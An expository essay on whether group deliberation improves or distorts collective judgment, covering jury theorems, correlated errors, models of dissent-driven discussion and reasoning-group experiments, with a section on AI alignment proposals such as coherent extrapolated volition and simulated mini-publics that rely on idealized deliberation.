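# Does group deliberation improve or distort collective judgment?

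## Deliberating groups and the AI proposals that rely on them

Juries, medical panels, company boards and citizens' assemblies all deliberate, meaning that their members exchange reasons and may revise their views before the group decides. Aggregation turns many judgments into one by a rule such as a vote or an average. A group can aggregate after deliberating, as a jury does, or without deliberating, as in a contest that averages everyone's written guesses.

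Researchers have found that discussion lets group members correct one another's mistakes but also lets mistakes spread. Bang and Frith (2017), in *Making better decisions in groups*, warn that group decisions can go wrong, yet they rate open discussion, in small groups with no time pressure, as an excellent way to use what the members know. They explain that members have to work out whose opinion deserves weight, and start from rough markers such as rank, experience and how confident someone sounds. Confidence can mislead, since people are often overconfident on hard problems and underconfident on easy ones. Argument lets members examine the evidence behind an opinion and adjust its weight. If that is why discussion works, it should work less well when nobody can give a reason that settles the question, because members then have to rely mostly on rank and confidence.

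### Better than what?

Any claim that discussion improved a judgment needs a standard and a baseline. The standard, where one exists, is a ground truth, which is a known correct answer against which a judgment can be scored. Choosing the baseline is harder than one might expect.

Suppose five people guess the weight of an ox that weighs 1,000 pounds. Their private guesses are 880, 950, 1,020, 1,070 and 1,130. After discussion, they agree on 1,050, which is 50 pounds off. The private guesses were off by 78 pounds on average, so the group did better than its average member. But it did worse than its best member, who was off by 20 pounds, and worse than the average of the five private guesses, 1,010, which is only 10 pounds off and requires no discussion.

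All three comparisons are legitimate, but they measure different things. Beating the average member is the easiest, because a group can do it without any discussion when some people guess high, others guess low, and their errors partly cancel. Bang and Frith recount that Francis Galton found this in a competition to guess an ox's weight, where the average entry was closer to the truth than the winning one. Beating the best member is harder, and the standard is slightly unfair, since the group usually learns who its best member was only afterwards. Only the comparison with a vote or average taken without discussion isolates the effect of talking.

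That last baseline can be very strong. In studies of skin and breast cancer diagnosis that Bang and Frith cite, the majority verdict of independent dermatologists was more accurate than the single best individual. This result depends largely on independence, meaning that, given the truth, one member's error doesn't help predict another's. The jury theorems show how much voting improves accuracy when this condition holds. Discussion can reduce independence, so it has to add enough new information or correct enough errors to make up for the loss.

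### Answers a member can show

Whether deliberation helps depends heavily on the question. Suppose five people are asked whether 91 is a prime number. Four say yes because it looks like one, and the fifth notices that 7 times 13 is 91. Without discussion, they would vote four to one for the wrong answer. About ten seconds of discussion would correct it, since the fifth person only has to say "7 times 13" and the others can check.

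The relevant property is demonstrability, the degree to which a correct answer can be shown to be correct to others who share the same concepts. It depends on the audience as well as the question, since a child who cannot yet multiply can't follow the multiplication that shows 7 times 13 is 91. When demonstrability is high, one member with the answer may be enough and the group can hope to match its best member, provided that someone thinks of the answer and speaks up.

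Guessing the ox's weight, by contrast, is a judgment task. The ox has an exact weight, but nobody can prove a figure just by looking at it. The members who guessed 1,020 and 1,130 can both offer reasons, such as the depth of the chest or other oxen they have seen weighed, and their reasons sound about equally good. Discussion will still shift people's guesses, perhaps towards that of the member with the most relevant experience, or perhaps towards that of the loudest.

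Many apparent contradictions in the evidence come from mixing the two kinds of task. Discussion tends to beat voting when groups solve arithmetic puzzles, but it may well add little or do harm when they estimate quantities. Both findings can be right, and neither supports a general claim about groups.

The evidence applies even less directly to questions of value, such as whether a chatbot should refuse to tell a racist joke. People can get the relevant facts right or wrong, and their arguments can be valid or invalid, but even after those are settled there may be no agreed answer to score anyone against. In that case, none of the three comparisons gives a number, because there is no error to measure. Bang and Frith's review mostly covers small groups, such as panels and committees, whose members agree on the problem they are trying to solve. People who disagree about values often don't agree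 even on that, so the results may not apply to them.

### What people would want after thinking it over

Some AI researchers have nevertheless proposed applying deliberation to AI and relying heavily on it. They start from the premise that nobody knows how to write down a complete and correct list of human values. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI alignment, illustrates the problem with the ancient Greeks, who would have told a superintelligence to maximize glorious deaths in battle if they had programmed it with their own values. These researchers propose specifying a process instead. An idealized-deliberation specification defines an AI's values as what certain people would conclude after deliberating under stated favourable conditions. The AI must then work out that conclusion and act on it.

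The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the first task of a superintelligent AI should be to find out what humankind would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". A person's volition is what they really want, which can differ from what they ask for if they are mistaken. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his volition is for box B. To extrapolate further, the AI would use a detailed model of Fred's mind to estimate what he would think if he had new knowledge, a year to reflect, or fifty more years of growing up. It would do this for everyone and look for wishes that agree.

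Fred's mistake is demonstrable, because opening the boxes would settle the argument. Yudkowsky expects much human disagreement to shrink this way, since some of it rests on wrong guesses about facts and some on poor solutions that more thought would fix. The condition about growing up together addresses the remaining disagreement, and it is the condition that makes CEV a proposal about groups. Yudkowsky says the AI has to try to model human interaction, rather than extrapolate the person you would become if you made your decisions alone in a padded cell. This is partly for accuracy and partly to capture the social forces that make people nicer. The AI may also leave out some influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk television.

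Yudkowsky is clear that the group should be everyone now alive. He dislikes the idea of giving wise and kind people more weight, and argues that programmers who wrote in their own criteria of wisdom would be taking over the world by proxy. The essay sketches how people's wishes would combine. Coherence depends on the strength and clarity of a preference as well as how many people hold it, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. It should take less agreement to block something than to make something specific happen. A few pages later, Yudkowsky reduces these rules to features that a good future might have, because building in compromise would make it too hard to replace the programmers' first design with a better one.

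Yudkowsky's essay does not specify who talks to whom, how large the groups are, in what order people speak, or whether the extrapolated people form an opinion before they hear everyone else's. This is partly deliberate. The definition includes the clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so the people in the model could choose better rules for themselves. But Yudkowsky concedes that one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum, so somebody has to choose an initial procedure. He also allows that different reasonable starting points might settle into different stable endpoints. If so, the way the simulated people influence each other in the first round could affect where they finish.

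Yudkowsky's later restatement on Arbital widens the gap. Its summary lists three conditions: that people knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast and consider all the arguments, and knew themselves perfectly with better self-control. It omits the earlier condition that people had grown up together. The article defends CEV as a procedure that people who disagree about values could still accept, and compares them to two scientists who dispute the mass of the electron but trust the same experimental method. The comparison holds up to a point. The electron has a mass, so we would eventually discover that a bad method was getting it wrong. But Yudkowsky doubts that every human embodies the same moral questions, so we might never discover that a way of combining people was bad.

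Paul Christiano's proposal begins with one person. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) tries to define a goal for an AI precisely enough to count as mathematics. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying values through a process. Christiano considered the result the first exact specification he knew of that would not obviously lead to something terrible, but not an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. His forum summary, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, describes putting an emulation of a human (a computer model of a particular brain) in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources and adopting whatever values it eventually decides on. The AI only needs to reason about what the emulation would probably decide, without running the process, much as one can have well-founded beliefs about the result of a calculation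 too long to carry out.

The group appears only in the comments. One reader imagined kidnapping someone and shutting them in a box for life to answer a single moral question, and thought the prisoner might become mentally ill after the first ten years and might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the emulated person would have unlimited computing power, and that one of the first things they would be likely to do is create a pleasant place to work and a community to join them: copies of themselves, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulated worlds like Earth. So a group may deliberate, but the first person decides who belongs to it and what its rules are. A community of one's own copies would be a strange deliberating body, since its members would start with the same blind spots. Another commenter objected that organizing such a society, keeping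 it productive and stopping everyone's values from drifting, including the founder's, is far too hard for one person. A third worried that small early choices about the environment could change the outcome of the whole process. These objections don't show that the idea must fail, but they do show that starting with one person postpones the question of how to run a group and leaves it to someone with no special training in doing so.

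Jan Leike's proposal comes closest of the three to something a company could build. *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (Leike, 2023), which he wrote while working on alignment at OpenAI, starts from mini-publics, in which small groups of randomly chosen citizens study a question, discuss it and decide. A reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is too expensive for the millions of small value questions an AI system raises. Leike would record real people deliberating with AI help and train a language model to imitate each participant, given a page or two about that person's upbringing, politics and moral views. Copies of the model with different backgrounds would then discuss each new question, and a rule would turn the result into an answer. He estimated in 2023 that a dollar of computing would pay for a deliberation that would take people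 tens of hours.

Leike describes the group's procedure in far more detail than the other two. Participants first get a neutral briefing. An AI can act as facilitator, helping participants understand each other and narrow their differences without taking a side. He names three ways to finish: talk until the group reaches a compromise, hold an ordinary or ranked vote, or use quadratic voting, where each extra vote on the same question uses more credits than the last, so that a minority can put many of its credits toward what it cares about most. He also describes a baseline without discussion, in which participants work alone and someone combines their written opinions. He prefers discussion because it lets people probe each other's views and learn which compromises are feasible. He considers it a drawback that so much depends on the method of aggregation. He does not specify the number of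 participants, who speaks first, how turns are shared out, or whether anyone records a private view before the discussion starts.

Leike's proposal is also less ambitious than CEV. The simulated citizens represent the values people hold now, so the system can reflect moral progress only after real people change their minds and someone records them again. Leike intends it as a cheap approximation to use alongside human decisions on important matters, and admits that its legitimacy is a problem because most people never take part. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) takes this objection further and argues against using language models to automate formal democratic decisions. It holds that democratic institutions serve six different values, and that language models cannot perform some of the functions involved, even in principle. On that view, a simulated assembly could fall short even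 if it reached the same verdicts as a real one.

### When the verdict is the target

When an ordinary committee talks itself into a mistake about whether a bridge will hold or a treatment will work, someone can in principle discover the mistake from the outcome. Under an idealized-deliberation specification, the group's conclusion defines what the AI should pursue. If the simulated members defer to whoever spoke first, that speaker's opinion becomes part of the goal, with everyone else's endorsement. A more capable AI does not solve this problem, because it will only predict the distorted verdict more accurately.

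Leike thinks the measure closest to what matters is whether a simulated mini-public reaches the same decision as a real one. But if the real group bullies its minority, an accurate simulation will do the same and still pass the test. His other check is to rerun the deliberation with different members and see how much the answer changes. This would reveal a verdict that depends on who took part, but it would miss a distortion that every version of the group shares. Yudkowsky considers adding a "Last Judge" who looks at the outcome and gives a single yes or no. That might stop a catastrophe, but it cannot correct a verdict that is only somewhat wrong.

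A fallback rule that sounds fair can give a small minority control of the future, as Yudkowsky explained in a note he added to the Arbital article in 2023, crediting Thomas Cederborg. In the example, people's representatives bargain over the future, and if the talks fail, one of them, drawn at random, becomes dictator. 99% of them would create a world worth +1 to the others, while 1% would sincerely like to create a hell worth −100. For an ordinary member, failed talks are then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is worse than the 0 they would get from a future with nothing in it. So the ordinary members do best to give the 1% everything in exchange for a promise not to build the hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the rule, and added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem, himself potentially included, was not reliably smart enough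 to implement CEV.

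## Jury theorems with and without discussion

A jury theorem relates the size of a group to the chance that its vote is correct. The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published the first one in 1785. His theorem shows how accurate a group can be if its members vote without discussion, which gives a baseline for judging whether discussion improves accuracy.

Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is right regardless of how anyone votes. The number of voters is odd, so they can't tie. Each voter has the same probability of picking the right option, which is above one half, and votes for what they actually believe (a later section covers why they might not). Their votes are independent. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right increases as the group grows and approaches 1.

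To find that probability, add up the chances of every outcome in which more than half the voters are right:

P(majority right) = Σ [n! / (h! (n − h)!)] × pʰ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, with h running from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here h is the number of voters who are right. The part in square brackets counts the ways to choose those h voters, and the rest is the probability of each way. With three voters and p = 0.6, exactly two can be right in three ways, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, and all three are right with probability 0.216. A majority is therefore right with probability 0.648. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, points out that the proof needs independence to multiply the voters' probabilities in this way.

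| Voters | Majority right if p = 0.6 | Majority right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% |

The last column shows the theorem in reverse. Voting amplifies whichever answer each voter is more likely to give, so if voters are wrong slightly more often than right, a large group is almost always wrong.

The first column of results is too optimistic for large groups. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time would produce a correct majority with probability 0.99999999987. Real electorates are much larger and still make mistakes. Dietrich and Spiekermann attribute this discrepancy to the independence assumption.

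### Votes that go wrong together

Voters' errors can be correlated even if the voters never talk or meet. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government in late 2007 that asks a panel of economists whether a recession is coming and keeps them from communicating. The economists still read the same reports, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and use the same theories to interpret them. If one gets it wrong, the others probably do too. Hot weather that gave them all headaches would also correlate their errors.

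A short calculation shows how much this costs. Count a right vote as 1 and a wrong vote as 0, so that each vote has variance p(1 − p). With n independent voters, the share of right votes has variance p(1 − p)/n. If every pair of votes has the same correlation r, the variance grows to p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)r]/n, because each vote now moves with the n − 1 others. An independent group would have that same variance if its size were

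n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

which is the effective number of independent votes. For 100 voters and r = 0.1, it is 100/10.9, or about 9. Adding people barely helps: 1,000 voters count as 9.9, and no number of voters can get past 1/r, which is 10.

Nine independent voters with p = 0.6 produce a correct majority about 73% of the time, compared with 98% for a hundred. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the same correlation r can arise in different ways. Suppose that all hundred voters copy a single person on one question in ten and vote independently on the rest. The correlation is again 0.1, but the majority is right about 94% of the time, because the copying affects only a tenth of the questions. A group's accuracy therefore depends on how its errors cluster as well as on their average correlation.

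The formula matters for the proposals to simulate a deliberating group because a computer can easily add members. A thousand simulated citizens whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to about two independent votes, and perfect copies of one person who all answer alike are equivalent to one. A later section covers how strongly the errors of AI agents correlate in practice.

### Trading independence for accuracy

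Discussion can raise p, the probability that each member votes correctly, by giving people facts and arguments they lacked. It can also raise r, the correlation between votes, because members then rely on the same information. Whether the gain in individual accuracy outweighs the increase in correlation depends heavily on group size.

In the extreme case, discussion raises each person's accuracy from 60% to 70% but makes everyone vote the same way. The majority is then right 70% of the time, the same as any one member. If the members had voted privately without discussion, the majority would have been right 64.8% of the time in a group of three, 68.3% in a group of five, 71.0% in a group of seven and 97.9% in a group of 101. Discussion therefore helps the group of three, slightly helps the group of five, slightly hurts the group of seven and badly hurts the group of 101. If discussion among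 the 101 produced a correlation of only 0.1 between their votes, they would be equivalent to about nine independent voters at 70% accuracy, and their majority would be right roughly 90% of the time, which is still worse than without discussion.

Discussion that correlates votes harms a large assembly's judgment only if the members' private votes were independent to begin with. If the members have all read the same misleading newspaper, they have already lost most of the benefit of numbers, so discussion can do less harm. It might even reduce the correlation by bringing in something the newspaper left out.

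Estlund argued that people can follow a leader without losing any independence. In one of his examples, an opinion leader who doesn't vote is right 80% of the time. Two followers are each right 60% of the time and agree with the leader 60% of the time. They are both right in 36% of cases, made up of 26% in which the leader is also right and 10% in which the leader is wrong. This is what independence requires, since 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Estlund compares them with two voters who are right 55% of the time and agree with the leader only by coincidence. Following the leader has made the followers more accurate, and the jury theorem still applies.

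The condition is that, for probabilities above one half, followers must be right at least as often as they agree with the leader. If the leader is right 80% of the time, a follower who agrees with the leader on a random 60% of questions is right only 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the time. To reach 60%, followers need some sense of when the leader is likely to be mistaken.

Estlund's example works, but it is hard to repeat in a large group. Both followers do better when the leader is right, which makes them more likely to be right or wrong together. To cancel this out, they have to disagree with each other more often than chance in some other way. In the example, they disagree on 60% of the questions that the leader gets right, when chance alone would give 47%. Estlund's second example is meant to avoid this, but some excess disagreement remains. When the leader is wrong, each follower is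 right half the time, yet both are right in 23.75% of cases rather than 25%. In a group of a thousand, people mostly can't disagree more often than chance, because at least two of any three must give the same answer to a yes-or-no question.

Estlund leaves open whether real voters behave this way. Dietrich and Spiekermann think influences very rarely cancel like this, especially when there are many voters. So Estlund is right that a shared influence doesn't automatically destroy independence, but a large group that follows one leader will probably still lose much of it.

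### A ceiling set by the evidence

In their own solution, Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that voters share influences and rebuild the theorem on that assumption. They define a "problem" as the right answer together with everything that affects more than one voter, such as common evidence, common theories and the weather. Once the problem is fixed, the only remaining influences are those that affect a single voter, so it is reasonable to treat the votes as independent.

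The drawback is that p, the probability that a voter is correct, now varies from problem to problem. It is above one half on easy problems and below one half on difficult ones, where the shared evidence misleads people. Suppose half of all problems are easy, with p = 0.99, and half are difficult, with p = 0.49. Each voter is right 74% of the time on average. But the majority in a very large group gets every easy problem right and every difficult one wrong, so it is right only 50% of the time, less often than a single voter.

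Dietrich and Spiekermann rule out such cases by assuming that p is at least as likely to be a given distance above one half as the same distance below it. For example, p must be 0.6 at least as often as 0.4. Larger groups then do at least as well as smaller ones, but their accuracy levels off at the share of problems that are easy, plus half the share on which p is exactly one half. If 80% of problems are easy and the rest are difficult, even a very large group is right only 80% of the time.

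Discussion is one of the shared influences, so it counts as part of the problem and no longer threatens independence in the new sense. It helps if it turns difficult problems into easy ones, but it can also do the opposite. If a persuasive bad argument moves p from 0.55 to 0.45, the majority in a large group goes from almost certainly right to almost certainly wrong. The concern is now whether discussion raises or lowers competence, which the theorem doesn't settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, also by Dietrich and Spiekermann, offers only a conjecture that discussion usually improves judgments.

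Dietrich and Spiekermann (2022) later modelled the discussion itself in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*. They treat each source of evidence as a number, positive if it favours one option and negative if it favours the other. The number is centred on +1 or −1, depending on which option is right, with random noise added. People add up the numbers they have and vote for the option the total favours. With five sources and noise of standard deviation 2, someone who has all five is right 86.8% of the time. No group can do better, however large it is and however well its members deliberate, because the total evidence sometimes favours the wrong option.

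Discussion can make the ceiling much easier to reach. Without it, Dietrich and Spiekermann can guarantee that a growing group approaches the 86.8% ceiling only if each member has a better than 87% chance of finding each source. Above that level, most members find all five sources, since 0.87 to the fifth power is about one half. With discussion, members can learn about sources they missed. In one example, people find each source only 20% of the time, but they share half of what they have and absorb 85% of what others share. A large enough group still approaches the ceiling.

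In their simulations, discussion also sometimes lowers accuracy, always because some evidence reaches too many members and so influences too many votes. In a talk on an earlier version of the paper, Dietrich and Spiekermann explained how this happens in groups of nine. If members rarely share evidence but readily absorb what others share, the group may hear only one source, which everyone takes in. If that source is misleading, it can change the outcome of the vote. Much the same happens when some evidence is far easier to explain or understand than the rest. Discussion can also hurt when members start with entirely separate evidence, because their votes are already nearly independent and partial sharing makes them less so. The 2022 paper recommends that groups share a lot and favour no piece of evidence over another, although some members may contribute more than others.

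### When only the dissenters speak

In that model, chance determines what people share. In real discussions, people often speak up because they think the group is about to make a mistake. *You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) models this behavior and finds that it can lead a group to the wrong decision when it was heading for the right one.

Suppose a town must choose between a park and a highway. There is a fixed stock of evidence, every item counts equally, and the park is better because more items support it. The discussion then runs as follows:

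1. Each person draws the same number of items at random and favours the option with more items in their hand.
2. The group takes a majority vote.
3. Everyone who disagrees with the majority discloses all the evidence they hold for their own side, unless it is already public. The majority stays silent.
4. Everyone adds the new items to what they know, and the group votes again.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat until nobody has anything new to disclose. People are sincere throughout, so those who argue for the highway believe in it.

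In Bauer and Haret's smallest example, five items of evidence favor the park, four favor the highway, and three people each draw three items. The first two people each hold two items for the park and one for the highway, so they vote for the park. The third holds one for the park and two for the highway. The park wins two to one, which is correct. The third person then objects and discloses both highway items. The first two had neither, so each now holds two items for the park and three for the highway, and they switch. The vote is now unanimous for the worse option. Since nobody dissents, nobody has a reason to mention the evidence for the park, even if the three people hold all five items between them.

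One might hope that this is just bad luck in a small group. Bauer and Haret prove that in large groups it depends on how much each person knew beforehand. Let G be the number of items for the better option, W the number for the worse one, and k the number each person draws, which they take to be odd to avoid ties. As the group grows, the following outcomes become almost certain:

| Items each person draws | With G = 60 and W = 40 | What happens |
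|---|---|---|
| k ≤ W | up to 39 | Right at first, then wrong, and stays wrong |
| W < k < (G + W)(W − 1)/G | 41 to 63 | Right at first, then wrong, then right |
| (G + W)(W + 1)/G < k < 2W | 69 to 79 | Right throughout |
| k ≥ 2W | 81 or more | Right throughout, with no dissenters |

The first vote is correct for Condorcet's reason: random draws favour the better option, so each person is right more than half the time. But a large group also contains many people who drew mostly evidence for the highway, and between them they hold all 40 items for it. Once they disclose these, someone can go on supporting the park only by having drawn more than 40 items in its favour. If people drew 39 or fewer, nobody can, and the discussion ends there. If they drew somewhat more, the majority still switches, but a few park supporters hold out. They are now the dissenters, so they disclose everything they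 have. In a large group that is all 60 items, and everyone switches back. If people drew more still, most park supporters never waver. (At 65 and 67 items, the proof doesn't determine what happens.)

The middle rows are encouraging, but Bauer and Haret admit that the first row is probably the realistic one. Few people look at 41 pieces of evidence out of 100 before forming an opinion. In the first row, each person sees a single item and is right 60% of the time. A large group of such people is almost certainly right if it votes without discussion, but almost certainly wrong if it discusses first.

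Bauer and Haret conclude that discussions should allow as many replies as people need, as computer science conferences often do when reviewers discuss papers. That would help in the second row, where stopping after one round would make the mistake final. It would not help in the first row, where the discussion stops because no park supporters are left to reply. Asking both sides to disclose would help there. If everyone shared all their evidence, a large group would see all 100 items and choose the park.

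Bauer and Haret's simulations of salience, meaning how easily people come across a piece of evidence, fit this explanation. They kept k below W and varied how often people drew evidence for the better option. When all items were equally easy to find, the final vote was almost always wrong, as the theorem predicts. When evidence for the better option was somewhat harder to find, accuracy rose sharply. Supporters of that option were then in the minority at the first vote, so they were the ones who spoke, and the evidence they disclosed usually decided the outcome. When the evidence was very hard to find, nobody supported the better option and the group immediately chose the wrong one. The simulations show that accuracy can depend heavily on which side starts in the minority, but a group can't use this to improve its decisions, because it would need to know the answer already to know which evidence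 to hide.

### What the models leave out

Bauer and Haret acknowledge that their model leaves out strategic behavior and the ability to reject evidence. The second omission seems especially important. A sensible park supporter who hears 40 arguments for the highway, all from people who want the highway, should suspect that there is another side. They might also take the first vote as a sign that many others had seen evidence for the park. People in the model do neither, so it probably exaggerates how easily a minority can win this way. They also have unlimited patience and memory, and never change their votes merely to fit in.

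Jury theorems also require the right answer to be fixed independently of the group's procedure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses. Questions about recessions and guilt meet this requirement. But if a proposal such as coherent extrapolated volition has no such independent answer, the theorems can't support it, because p, the probability that a voter is right, has no meaning.

Finally, Bauer and Haret's model treats a proof as just one item of evidence. Suppose one member of a group notices that 7 times 13 is 91, which proves that 91 isn't prime, while the others have four vague reasons for thinking it is. In the model, the vague reasons outweigh the proof four to one.

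## How arguments spread correct answers

People who see a proof usually accept it instead of weighing it as one piece of evidence among many. Psychologists have tested how reliably this happens by giving groups puzzles that most people get wrong on their own.

### Four cards

The best-known example is the selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards they must turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other".

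Many people choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule:

- E could have an odd number on the back, so it needs checking.
- K is a consonant, and the rule doesn't cover consonants.
- 4 can't break the rule. A vowel on the back would fit it, and a consonant would be irrelevant.
- 7 could have a vowel on the back, which would break the rule.

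Moshman and Geil (1998) had students discuss the task in small groups, and 70% to 80% of them solved it. Only 10% to 20% of comparable students solved it alone, according to Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*. Later experiments found smaller but still large gains. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, cite one experiment with 9% correct alone and 50% correct in groups, and one from Japan with 20% correct alone and 63% correct in groups.

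*Due deference to denialism* (Levy, 2017) describes a study that asked six sets of people, including managers and psychologists who study reasoning, to guess how well individuals and groups would do on the task. All six greatly underestimated how much discussion helps.

Levy also notes that transcripts show members accepting the right answer because of the arguments for it. But answers can also spread without argument. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (2007), Maciejovsky and Budescu had people compete in auctions based on the card task instead of discussing it. They learned roughly as much as people in ordinary groups, mainly because they saw which choices paid off and could pool information.

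### How many members have to be right?

Most people get the card task wrong on their own, so a majority vote without discussion would nearly always be wrong too. Discussion must therefore produce group answers in some way other than majority rule.

Psychologists use social decision schemes to describe how many members must start with the right answer for the group to end up with it. The members needn't have agreed to follow a scheme. The table shows what three schemes imply for a group of five.

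| Scheme | Members who must be right | Group right if 10% solve it alone | Group right if 20% solve it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth wins | 1 | 41% | 67% |
| Truth-supported wins | 2 | 8% | 26% |
| Majority wins | 3 | 1% | 6% |

Only the "truth wins" prediction comes close to Moshman and Geil's result, and it is slightly too low, so some groups must have found the answer when no member had it at the start. Massolo and Traversi (2025), in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, confirm that this happened. One member may see that the 4 is irrelevant while another sees that the 7 matters, and together they have the solution.

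Patrick Laughlin, the psychologist who did much of the research on these schemes, found that the number of members needed to decide the group's answer falls as demonstrability rises. On mathematical problems, one member is usually enough. On matters of taste or judgment, the group tends to go with its majority, which researchers sometimes define as two thirds.

Working out a hidden rule from examples falls in between. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, compared groups of four with four people working separately on such problems. The groups proposed correct rules about as often as the second-best individual, as one would expect if a correct idea needs one other supporter. But they matched the best individual at avoiding rules that didn't fit the evidence. This makes sense because one counterexample can refute a rule, but no number of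 examples can prove that it is the only one that fits.

### Arguments or confidence?

"Truth wins" may be due to confidence rather than argument. People who have solved a puzzle may sound surer than the others, who may simply follow whoever sounds surest. Trouche and colleagues ran four experiments to separate the effect of confidence from that of argument.

In the first experiment, 42 students in Paris answered three trick questions. One asked the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people are inclined to say 10. Each student then read a short printed argument by an earlier participant, which gave no sign of how confident its author was. Students switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 18 of the 40 cases where they read an argument for it, but they never switched away from the right answer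 in the 35 cases where they read an argument for a wrong one.

The second experiment used a harder puzzle. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. Of 166 people who gave this wrong answer, 39% switched after reading the argument for yes. The more confident half switched slightly more often than the less confident half (42% against 36%), though the difference could easily be chance. As a check, Trouche and colleagues altered the puzzle so that the same argument no longer worked, and only one person in 26 accepted it.

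These people only read a single argument, but in the third experiment, 98 Swiss students tried the Linda puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In all 11 groups where someone had solved it alone, the group adopted that person's answer, and in five of these a single member won over everyone else. In four of the 11, the most confident member had been wrong. Trouche and colleagues left out one group that rejected a member's correct answer, because that group had argued, quite reasonably, that a widower may be neither "married" nor "not married". Many students also understood the argument rather than just accepting it. Of the 55 who ended up with the right answer, 31 could then solve two new versions of the puzzle, including one where the answer really was "cannot be determined".

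In the fourth experiment, with 151 ten-year-olds, the correct answer spread less reliably on one of three arithmetic problems. On the other two, it won in 14 of the 15 groups that had a correct member. On the third it won in only 8 of 13, and confidence predicted the outcome about as well as correctness did. That problem was modelled on an old puzzle about a man who buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. He makes $20, since he spends $140 and takes in $160. But the claim that he lost $10 by buying the horse back also sounds like proper accounting. Even when an answer can be proved, it may be hard to convince someone who has a plausible argument for a different one.

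In earlier studies, confidence had seemed to matter more. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) gave pairs of people easy mathematical problems, and when the more confident partner was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs adopted the wrong answer. Aramovich and Larson (2013) found that when only one member had the right answer and was unsure of it, that person sometimes never mentioned it. Trouche and colleagues reply that these studies used multiple-choice questions, so some of the "correct" members had probably guessed and had no argument to offer. That may explain much of the difference, but members who do have a good argument can still fail to persuade the group because they don't speak up.

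### Why people might reason better together

In their argumentative theory, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber try to explain why people who reason poorly alone do much better in groups. They propose that people evolved the ability to reason in order to argue with each other. Speakers look for reasons that will convince others, and listeners check those reasons so that they aren't easily misled. *Reasoning Is for Arguing* (Mercier and Landemore, 2012) applies the theory to political deliberation.

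A speaker who wants to win an argument gains little by looking for reasons against their own view, so people look mostly for reasons that support it, a habit called confirmation bias. A listener benefits from accepting good reasons and rejecting bad ones, so we should expect people to judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. Someone thinking alone finds plenty of reasons for their view but does little to check them.

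The theory leads to a prediction about groups. Suppose Ann wants to close a road and Bob wants to keep it open. Ann brings up the best reasons for closing it and looks for holes in Bob's case, and Bob does the reverse. Between them, they search both sides and check both sides, even though neither is being impartial. Now suppose they both want to close the road. Each offers reasons the other hadn't thought of, neither has much motive to criticise them, and they both leave more certain than they arrived. Mercier and Landemore conclude that discussion should help when views differ and do harm when they agree. (A later section covers the way like-minded groups become more extreme.)

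Some evidence fits well with the idea that arguments help correct answers spread. In a 1989 experiment by Sniezek and Henry, groups of three estimated how many Americans die from various causes. The groups were more accurate than their average member, and nearly a third of them beat their best member. They did better when their members had disagreed more beforehand. In a study by Hansen, people who discussed a political issue with family and friends mostly learned facts that supported their own side. At an organised weekend with people of other views, they learned more facts that supported the other side.

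Mercier and Landemore suggest taking a quick poll before a discussion. If everyone already agrees, the group can skip the discussion or appoint someone to argue the opposite case.

The weakest part of the theory is probably the idea that people judge others' arguments well. Levy points out that people examine claims they dislike much more carefully than claims they like, which could lead them to reject good arguments as well as bad ones. The Linda experiment suggests that people can overcome this bias, but the argument it used was a single, conclusive sentence. Trouche and colleagues acknowledge that many earlier studies found that prior beliefs distort how people judge arguments, and suggest that their own argument was simple enough to produce a flash of understanding.

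### When everyone believes the conclusion

Massolo and colleagues gave 239 Argentinian students eight short arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed from the premises, a task where beliefs and logic can conflict. Half the students worked alone and half in groups of three to five that had to reach a consensus. One argument was roughly that no writer is an actress and some famous women are actresses, so some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is obviously true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. If every writer were a famous woman who didn't act, both premises could hold and the conclusion would be false.

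| | Alone | In groups |
|---|---|---|
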